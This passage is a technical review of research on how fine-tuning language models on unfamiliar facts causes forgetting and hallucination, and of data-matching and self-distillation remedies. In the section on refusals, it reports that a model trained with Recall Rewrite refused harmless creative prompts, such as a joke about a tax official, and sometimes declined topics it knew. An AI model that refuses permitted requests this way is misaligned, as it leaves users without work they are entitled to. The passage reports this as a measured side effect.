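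Changing the target for Unknown questions to "I don't know" also reduced the damage. With half the training set relabelled, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at its best point and after 50 epochs. Between those two points, the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, so its right answers fell from about 36% of all questions to 34%. This drop was half as large as the one from training on the true answers, but the model started with fewer right answers because it abstained so often.

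### Imitation, capacity or interference

Researchers have three main explanations for the damage. The imitation explanation, which extends Schulman's argument, is that a model trained on answers it doesn't know learns to guess, even on questions it could have answered correctly. The capacity explanation is that the weights can store only a limited amount of information, so new facts displace old ones. The interference explanation is that a model represents similar things in similar ways, so storing a fact about one town also changes its answers about other towns.

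Gekhman and colleagues favoured the imitation explanation because the damage reached seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, as a general habit of guessing would produce. For example, learning where places are made the model worse at naming a company's founder. For these questions the formula is $36.2 + 3.2k - 3.0u$, so learning a training set that is half Unknown lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. But this drop is only about a third as large as the drop on the kinds of fact in the training data, as the interference explanation would predict.

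Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found what looks like more direct evidence of imitation. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts with LoRA, a widely used type of adapter. Before this training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of their 21,036 questions. After ten epochs on a single Unknown fact, it declined 758, and with ten Unknown facts it declined none. But adding ten HighlyKnown facts to the single Unknown one also reduced refusals to zero. Training on short, direct answers seems to remove a model's refusals whether or not it already knows the facts in them.

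Their results are hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation. Learning ten facts turned 409 of the model's 2,732 HighlyKnown facts into Unknown ones, and ten facts can't fill up a model with 8 billion parameters. In some of these runs, a single answer replaced many others. The models trained on ten Unknown facts, with at most one HighlyKnown fact added for each, answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 replies. This mostly didn't happen with larger training sets, perhaps because their answers were more varied.

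### Lost facts or lost access?

These language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the usual account of how a transformer recalls a fact about a person, early attention layers combine the parts of the name, feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has stored about that name, and late attention layers move the relevant detail to the position where the answer begins. Fine-tuning could damage the stored facts or the steps that retrieve them.

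Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* by training a small transformer from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early drop. Fine-tuning on people already in the pre-training data didn't cause this damage, and it raised accuracy from around 50% to nearly 70% for those who had rarely appeared there.

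The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a tiny network with no attention layers. They concluded that new entries in the feed-forward layers corrupt the old ones.

The model can still hold old facts after the early collapse in recall. In a similar experiment, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined more slowly, all while the model trained only on new facts. The recovered facts must still have been in the weights, since nothing in the training data could have taught them again. The answers to the new facts determined which old facts followed this pattern. The model was pre-trained on two separate groups of facts, A and B, then fine-tuned on new facts whose answers overlapped only with group B. Recall of A followed the pattern, while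 recall of B stayed mostly intact.

#### Attention to names

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, attribute more of the damage to attention. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes: birth year, death year, field of study and university. For one model, all the questions were about people in those biographies. For each of four others, the questions about one attribute were all about new people.

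Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by half or more, even for known people. It fell from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. Accuracy on the other attributes fell much less. This damage appeared after three epochs, although the models needed about 20 to learn most of the new facts, so it resembles the early collapse more than the late decline in PaLM 2-S. The damage was much milder when the questions about the affected attribute still included some known people. A small number of new facts could do serious harm if the training data had no known facts of the same kind.

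Dang and colleagues found that when accuracy fell, the model also paid less attention to the person's name as it began its answer. Zucchet and colleagues observed stable attention, and different baselines may explain the discrepancy. Zucchet and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned on known facts, which itself increases attention to names. Some of the difference Dang and colleagues found may therefore come from increased attention in the comparison model rather than decreased attention in the model they tested.

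To test whether attention was a cause, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. With the penalty, accuracy fell much less on the affected attribute and on a set of real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty. Since the model recalled more while attending less to names, the drop in attention can't be the whole cause of the lost accuracy.

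Their other remedy was to put known facts at the end of training. When the last 20% of the examples were about known people, accuracy on the four attributes came close to that of the model trained only on known people. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. The remedy also helped with an attribute that was missing from the final examples, so it did more than reteach particular answers. This again suggests that many of the old facts had remained in the weights.

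Dang and colleagues also tested how the damage spreads from one question to another. They trained models on new facts in a reasoning task, such as saying whether a person's birth year is odd, then tested them on known people with the original and reworded questions. Averaged over 12 tasks, accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original wording, 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (whether the year is even), and 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words. The damage depended more on wording than on meaning, which is consistent with interference. It is also consistent with imitation, since the blind guess described by Kang and colleagues could spread to questions worded like the unfamiliar ones.

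### Learning new facts without losing old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, tests how to prevent the damage and which explanation is right. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. It then fell by 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Without the Unknown questions there was no such fall.

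They then tried training only some of the weights, and tried several ways of limiting how much the model changed. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | New facts in the training set | Other HighlyKnown facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
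| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts. Training only part of each feed-forward layer gave results in between. One version learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88.3% accuracy on the old ones. On the whole, the damage depended on how much the model learned, not on which weights were trained. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the attention block's weight matrices.

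Self-distillation was the only method that taught the new facts and kept most of the old ones. It works as follows.

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of it, called the teacher.
3. Train the model on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving its predictions away from the teacher's.

In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right),$$

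where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model still has to give the new answer, but it pays for any change in its predictions. This cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2. A weaker penalty let the model learn faster and forget more, while a stronger one protected the old facts but slowed learning considerably. Freezing the teacher before the first epoch worked badly, because the penalty then held the model back from learning the format.

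Self-distillation also worked for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their accuracy on the old facts was about 95% with self-distillation, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The 93.4% for new facts is accuracy on the training questions. Kaplan and colleagues chose isolated facts and didn't test whether the model could use them in other ways. Their result shows that a model can memorise thousands of new answers with little damage to old facts, but not that it knows the new facts as well as the ones it retained.

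### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To distinguish between the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Half of the experiment used names made from parts of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other half used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the kind of answer and the training method were the same in both halves, and the models learned all the new facts. The models then had to answer questions about real places that they had known the answers to before this training.

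Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. Facts about random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. This difference is evidence against two explanations of the damage. If training on unknown answers taught the model to guess, both kinds of name should do the same damage. If new facts used up limited space, the damage should grow with the number of facts for both kinds.

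Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like string with pieces of a random identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representations of each kind of name and of real cities. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

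| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more similar the new names were to real city names, the more the model forgot. This steady trend is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two extremes, which differ in many ways besides similarity.

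The model's internal representations of real places changed more when the damage was greater. They shifted by about 5% in every condition as the model learned the format. With name-like places and no self-distillation, the shift then grew to about 11%. It stayed near 5% with random identifiers, or when self-distillation was used with name-like places.

These results are strong evidence against the capacity explanation but weaker evidence against the imitation explanation. Random identifiers are easy to tell apart from the names of real cities, so a model could learn to guess when asked about identifiers and still answer normally about Milan. The graded experiment has the same weakness, since a guessing habit should also spread more easily between names that look alike. The success of self-distillation is harder to explain by imitation, because the model still trains on thousands of answers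 it didn't know, yet recalls old facts almost as well as before.

### A memory with overlapping keys

Why should similarity matter so much? Kaplan and colleagues answer with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a *key* $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. The memory $W$ is a table of numbers that adds together one product for every stored fact, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ comes from multiplying the memory by both vectors:

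$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles, looking up Milan would retrieve only Milan's entry, but real keys overlap, so each lookup also retrieves small amounts of the entries for similar subjects.

Now suppose the model takes one training step on a new fact, that Bergadena is in Greece. The score of any answer $y$ for Milan changes by

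$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets multiply two vectors to give a single number. The part before the multiplication sign says how strongly the step favours each answer. The part after it is the *key overlap*, which says how much of that push reaches Milan. If the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1, and the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, it also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7. With an overlap of 0.05, it raises it by only 0.05. When enough of these pushes add up, Greece overtakes Italy and the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

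Pushes from different new facts partly cancel out because they favour different answers. Their combined effect therefore grows with the square root of the total squared overlap, $S = \sum_j \rho_j^2$, where $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the old subject's key and that of new fact $j$. The chance of forgetting is roughly

$$g\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. More new facts, greater overlap and a higher learning rate all increase forgetting. A larger lead reduces it, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts suffered more than HighlyKnown ones. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MaybeKnown questions by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%.

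The account also explains why self-distillation works better than a penalty on the weights. The harmful changes are changes in the scores of answers, which self-distillation penalises directly, whereas a penalty on the weights restrains all changes equally, including harmless ones. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

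The formula correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of name, but it fails if the measured cosine similarities are used as the key overlaps. For a million random identifiers, $S$ would be about $10^6 \times 0.45^2 \approx 200{,}000$. For 10,000 name-like places, it would be about $10^4 \times 0.71^2 \approx 5{,}000$. The identifiers should have done more damage, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Cosine similarity may overstate the overlap that matters, for example if all the vectors share a large common part that plays no role in recall. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts rankings. Their proof also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which isn't true when a million places are assigned to a few hundred countries.

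The choice of answers may matter more than their experiments suggest. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels hardly changed the damage, which stayed between 38 and 41 points for name-like places. But they spread the answers evenly, so no single country could dominate the model's responses as "Alençon" did. They also compared only total losses, while *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* tracks recall over time and finds that the choice of answers can turn a temporary collapse into steady forgetting.

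### Ordinary instruction data

Because most instruction data aren't lists of facts, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They used a larger model to find the facts mentioned in the examples and wrote test questions about some of them, then kept the 229 questions that the base model reliably answered.

| Model | Accuracy on known facts at the end (%) | Replies preferred to reference replies after four epochs (%) |
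|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning lost 7.4 points from its peak of 86.9% after three epochs. The loss from the base model was only 2.6 points, or about six questions. Stopping at the peak would have given the best factual accuracy of all, although a developer judging by replies alone would have trained for one more epoch. The pattern resembles the one in PaLM 2-S, where fine-tuning first makes known facts easier to recall and later makes some of them harder. Differences of one or two points in the last column are within the normal variation between runs.

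*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) also reports modest damage in more realistic training. Harmon counted questions that models answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, correcting for guessing. Across several model sizes, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. So did SFT or reinforcement learning applied to base models. These counts don't separate the effect of unknown facts from the effect of the rest of the training data.

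### What is left of the case for matching

The experiments confirm that ordinary fine-tuning on unknown facts can damage known ones, but they weaken the case for always excluding unknown facts from fine-tuning data. A developer who doesn't need the new facts can protect old knowledge by leaving them out, stopping training early or freezing the right weights. These methods work because they keep the model from learning the new facts. A developer who does need the new facts can use self-distillation, which requires running a second copy of the model during training.

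Training only on facts a model already knows well can also weaken its recall of other facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from around 16% to under 5%, but it was about 14% after training that included Unknown facts. They suggest that practice on easy facts made the model worse at retrieving those it knew less well. For a developer who wants a model to use everything it has stored, the best matched data would include facts the model recalls only some of the time.

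Nobody has yet shown that self-distillation works as well in the largest models. Kaplan and colleagues tested models no larger than 8 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion, but those experiments don't include self-distillation. The memory formula gives some reason to expect less interference in larger models, since their vectors have more dimensions, but interference also depends on how the keys overlap and how strongly each model's facts are stored.

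It is also unclear how the penalty affects corrections, because these experiments don't report results for false beliefs separately from gaps in knowledge. If the teacher's answer is that Pluto is the ninth planet, the penalty pushes the model to keep that answer while the training target pushes it to change. The model may still learn the correction, as it learned most Unknown answers, but it might need more training or a weaker penalty. A developer would probably want to turn the penalty off for examples that correct an error.

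The largest gap concerns questions that the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. Schulman warned mainly about models that answer questions when they don't know the answer. Interference can't explain those errors, because there was no stored fact to damage. Imitation can, and it fits the guesses that replaced abstentions in Meta's ConfQA experiment. Interference may therefore account for much of the knowledge a model loses in fine-tuning, and imitation for its tendency to guess when it never had the knowledge. Self-distillation could address both problems if the teacher already abstains when it should, but a teacher that always guesses would train the student to guess too.

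## What matched data gain and cost in practice

Most experiments so far used questions with one short answer, which a developer can keep, drop or replace as a whole. Real instruction data are harder to match to a model. In Open Assistant, a public set of crowd-sourced conversations, the average answer to an opening message makes 18.5 claims, and a model may know most but not all of them. A developer has to edit such answers claim by claim or have the model write new ones. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on the same 3,468 examples.

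### One answer, four methods

One prompt in the set asks what dark matter is. The contributor's answer defines it and correctly adds that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model Qwen 3 4B gives 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) would replace the whole answer. In this method, a model first sorts the prompts by whether they call for facts. Prompts that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, keep their human answers. For a factual prompt, the base model writes a new answer after seeing five similar prompts with their human answers. If its new answer on dark matter included a percentage, it would probably be 27%, and SFT would train the model to repeat its own mistake.

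UNIT-Cut keeps the human answer but deletes the claims the model is least confident about. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measure confidence one token at a time. They take the tokens the model considers likeliest at that point, and a second model sorts out which would preserve the claim's meaning and which would contradict it. The token's score is

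$$\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}.$$

Suppose that where the percentage belongs, the model gives 10% to "85", 60% to "27" and 30% to words that would turn the sentence into a different kind of statement. The score for "85" is $0.10/(0.10+0.60) \approx 0.14$. The confidence in the whole claim is the product of its tokens' scores, so here it can't exceed 0.14. UNIT-Cut removes the least certain quarter of the claims in the dataset, and a language model joins the rest into fluent answers. Because the cut-off is relative, it would remove about a quarter of the claims even if the model knew them all.

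Evidence Rewrite, one of Becker and colleagues' two new methods, starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does. It has the model expand that answer, splits the result into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Only supported claims go into the training answer, so the 27% figure should no longer apply.

Their other method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim.

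1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini marks each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an entailing answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
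6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

Recall Rewrite requires two questions in case the wording of one gives the answer away, and it tolerates two contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers. On dark matter, all ten answers contradicted the 85% figure, so Recall Rewrite deleted that sentence and kept the rest. This removed a true statement and left the model's error uncorrected.

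For Qwen, 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge passed the test, and 302 answers became refusals. Some decisions were plainly wrong. The claim that Warsaw became the Polish–Lithuanian capital in 1596 failed although nine of the ten answers gave the right year, because the questions also asked for the city and three answers got that wrong. GPT-5 mini also refused a logic puzzle about pizza from which it had removed no claims. The GPT-5 mini calls cost $44. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, plus the computation for the base model's answers.

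### Fewer false claims, and sometimes fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, a more varied test on which models are usually more accurate. An automated checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or web search results. The numbers of false claims in the table are approximate, calculated from the other two figures.

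| Training data | Biographies: refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true (%) | WildHalu: refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 | 73.0 |
| UNIT-Cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 80.1 |
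| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.2 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of true claims, but UNIT-Cut's results are more attractive. In biographies, UNIT-Cut removed about a third of the false claims but also removed 18 true ones. On WildHalu, it removed almost a quarter of the false claims and slightly increased the number of true ones.

Wu and colleagues' own tests also favour UNIT-Cut, although they show a larger loss of informativeness for one model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on various mixtures of long human-written answers, and UNIT-Cut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. In one comparison that used a full dataset, the share in Llama's biographies rose from 50% to 71%. GPT-4o also judged how informative the answers were, regardless of whether they were true. Llama's answers became less informative in every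 comparison, but Qwen's became more informative in 11 of 16.

#### Why did FLAME fail here?

FLAME produced slightly worse results than the original answers, which conflicts with the benefit Lin and colleagues reported for the much larger Llama-2 70B. When their model wrote biographies, SFT on human answers gave 21.1 true and 26.8 false claims per answer, while SFT on FLAME's data gave 19.9 true and 19.5 false. The benefit was smaller on a second test and absent on a third.

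Model size could explain the difference. When the base model writes its own training answers, it is trained on its own mistakes, and a small model makes more of them. In the FLAME study, 39% of the claims in Llama-2 7B's biographies were true before any fine-tuning, compared with 53% for the 70B model. A model's own answer may also be a confident guess, and training on such answers teaches the model to guess.

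Becker and colleagues also tested only half of FLAME. The full method adds preference training, in which a fact-checker uses outside documents to choose between the model's answers, and this provides information about truth that matching alone doesn't. With that step, the 70B model made more true claims than a model with standard SFT and preference training (25.9 against 24.6 per biography) and fewer false ones (28.5 against 35.0).

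An earlier experiment in the FLAME study does support the idea behind matching, because training on more accurate data didn't make the model more accurate. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised the share of true claims to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these biographies and tested it without documents. Only 35.7% of its claims were true, compared with 37.9% after training on biographies it had written unaided. The gap was much wider with preference training. Rewarding the document-based biographies over the unaided ones brought the share down to 23.5%, while rewarding the more accurate of the unaided biographies raised it to 41.6%. Preference training can amplify any difference between two sets of answers, including length, so unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause.

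#### Flagging doubtful claims

Deleting an uncertain claim removes information a reader might want. Wu and colleagues therefore tried UNIT-Ref, which leaves the human answer intact and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. Training on these data teaches the model to write similar lists after its own answers.

The models learned to identify the claims in which they had low confidence, but not the false ones. On a measure that averages the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, they scored between 49% and 55%, where chance is 50%. The best possible cut-off on the confidence score would have reached just 57% to 66%, so the score is a poor guide to truth. That is less of a problem for UNIT-Cut, which only has to find claims that are unfamiliar to the model, because the human answers in the training data are presumably mostly true.

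### Refusals and the score

The published results also include a score called FActScore, which averages the share of true claims over all 500 prompts. In Becker and colleagues' version, a refusal counts as 100% true, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. For biographies, the score rose from 34.1 with the original answers to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. If $s$ is the average for the 248 people whom the Recall Rewrite model did describe, then

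$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248 \times s}{500} = 76.4,$$

which gives $s \approx 52$. The same calculation for the model trained on the original answers gives about 34, so more than half of the 42-point gain comes from counting refusals as correct.

The share of true claims excludes refusals, so it still overstates Recall Rewrite's advantage. The Recall Rewrite model's 56.2% covers only the people it answered about, while the other model's 36.0% covers nearly everyone, including the most obscure. On the 248 people both models described, the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (49% true), and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56%). The improvement for the same people is therefore about 8 points rather than 20. It comes from shorter biographies, with about 30% fewer true claims and almost 50% fewer false ones.

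Refusing is still useful if a model refuses the right questions, and this model mostly did. It declined to describe 248 people whom the other model did describe, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true. For example, the other model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. On WildHalu, the refusals were less accurate. Eight of the 55 refusals were on subjects that the other model described mostly correctly, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the other model's claims were true.

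The model also learned to refuse harmless requests that need no facts. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative ones such as writing a joke about a tax official. Its training data contained mistaken refusals of similar requests. Otherwise its general abilities changed little. Its average score on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9.

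Recall Rewrite's lead in biographies depends a lot on abstention training, as recommended under the boundary view, as well as on matching. In a further experiment with 100 refusals in the training data instead of 302, and the other answers unchanged, the model refused only 66 biographies. The share of true claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-Cut's 45.1%, and the model still made about 2,000 fewer true claims than the UNIT-Cut model. Stricter matching did help when the number of refusals stayed at 100. When a claim counted as known only if at least three questions each got two entailing answers, the share of true claims rose to 49.8%, and the model made slightly more of them.

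### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods change length, wording and the number of refusals as well as the facts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using known facts. To test that effect, Becker and colleagues built three training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied how many of the claims that needed knowledge were known to Qwen.

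| Known claims in training (%) | Biographies: refusals | True claims | Share true (%) | WildHalu: refusals | True claims | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse often. A likely reason is that when the answers also state unfamiliar facts, unfamiliarity distinguishes refusals from answers less well, so the model is less likely to learn to refuse when it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues found a similar effect when they placed "I don't know" at random.

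The share of true claims was almost the same with the 0% and 50% known training sets, then jumped with the 100% set. Answers in the 100% set were longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two sets, so the improvement doesn't come from training on shorter answers. Nobody tested a level between 50% and 100%, which is where real data lie. For example, 79% of the relevant claims in Open Assistant are already known to Qwen by this measure. The results therefore don't show whether removing half of the unknown claims would bring half of the benefit or almost none.

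### Internal belief or outside evidence

A developer who wants training answers to match a model's beliefs could look for those beliefs inside the model instead of asking it questions. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this with three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten texts on each of many topics: people, book and film plots, and medical terms. The researchers split the texts into claims and filtered the claims in two ways. The external filter kept claims that a Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter used a probe, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, to predict from the model's activations whether a claim was true.

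To rule out differences in length, they kept equal numbers of claims from each source. They then fine-tuned the models on the filtered texts and measured accuracy on new subjects. These are the results for Mistral 7B on biographies.

| Training texts | Share of true claims afterwards (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 10.1 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 10.6 |
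| Model's own, random claims kept | 53.4 | 12.5 |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5 | 11.2 |
| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6 | 10.5 |

With the models' own texts, the internal filter led to higher accuracy than the external filter in all nine combinations of model and subject, though by only 0.1 points in one. Its training data were less accurate, however, since Wikipedia supported 64% to 86% of the claims it kept and, by definition, all of those the external filter kept. The internal filter's true figures may be higher, because the automatic checker sometimes rejects true claims, especially vague ones. The matching view predicts that the internal filter would do better despite its less accurate data. The result also fits Ren and colleagues' finding that wrong answers that match what a model learned in pre-training can do less harm than right answers that conflict with it.

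The "internal" filter depends partly on the external one, because the researchers trained its probe on the external filter's labels. The training examples covered different people, plots and terms from those the probe later filtered, so it had to rely on some general trace of truth or familiarity in the activations. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the external filter did slightly better.

The main reservation about the internal filter is that it can favor vague claims over specific ones. Where the filters' selections differed for George Washington, the internal filter kept "He was taught the classics" and the external filter kept his birth at Popes Creek Landing. Models trained on vague claims then write vague claims, which are harder to get wrong. For example, one fine-tuned model's entire biography of the physicist Gregor Wentzel was "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

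Shorter answers explain much of the rest of the gain. Training Mistral on a random selection of its own claims raised accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%, half of the total gain from the internal filter. The random selection did not use any information about what the model knew. It may have helped by letting a model asked for ten claims stop before it runs out of things it knows.

### Leaving the data alone

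Instead of deleting a doubtful claim, a developer can train the model to be less sure of it. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, mark the factual parts of each training answer and give every sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the sentence is poorly supported. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on the higher score. Training then adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the target token, the loss for that token is, in simplified form,

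$$-\log p - c\log(1-p),$$

where $c$ grows with the risk. The first term pushes $p$ towards 1 and the second pushes it down. The sum is lowest at $p = 1/(1+c)$, so with $c = 0.25$ the model aims for a probability of 0.8 instead of certainty.

The penalty applies only if the target is already the model's top choice and would remain so after losing some of its probability to the alternatives. This keeps the penalty from making the model prefer a different answer, but it also exempts the riskiest statements. Under the method's formula, a token with the maximum risk score would lose all of its probability, so it would not remain the top choice.

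PRISM raised the average on three factual tests by 0.5 points for Qwen 3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, without lowering the average on general abilities. The gain for Qwen 3 4B was sensitive to the penalty's strength, and the model's factual average was below that of ordinary SFT when the penalty was one-tenth or five times as strong. Xu and colleagues also tried NOVA, which drops whole examples that are unfamiliar to the model. It improved the factual average for both Qwen models but lowered Llama's by 4.3 points.

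These tests provide little evidence about what the models know. Two of them supply five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a supplied text. They measure how well a model uses documents, which is a different skill from recalling facts or recognising when it can't recall them.

### Knowing more or claiming less

Matched data mostly make models claim less. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, no method raised the number of true claims by even 1%, though that number should rise if matched data helped models recall more. The methods improved accuracy by removing false claims, and they differed in how many true ones they also removed.

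A matched model sometimes answers correctly where the ordinary one is wrong. Asked about Monocle3, the model trained on the original answers described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells, with 15 true claims and no false ones. Recall Rewrite only removes facts from the training data, so the base model must have held this knowledge already. But the Recall Rewrite model made more false claims than the ordinary model on 78 of the WildHalu prompts, and it wrongly said that the Pokémon Glaceon has wings.

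Whether making fewer claims is an improvement depends on how the model is used. Replacing UNIT-Cut with Recall Rewrite in the biography test removes about 2,500 true claims and 4,100 false ones. This is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 60% as much harm as a true one does good. That is a safe assumption for medical advice, but less so for a list of ideas the user will check.

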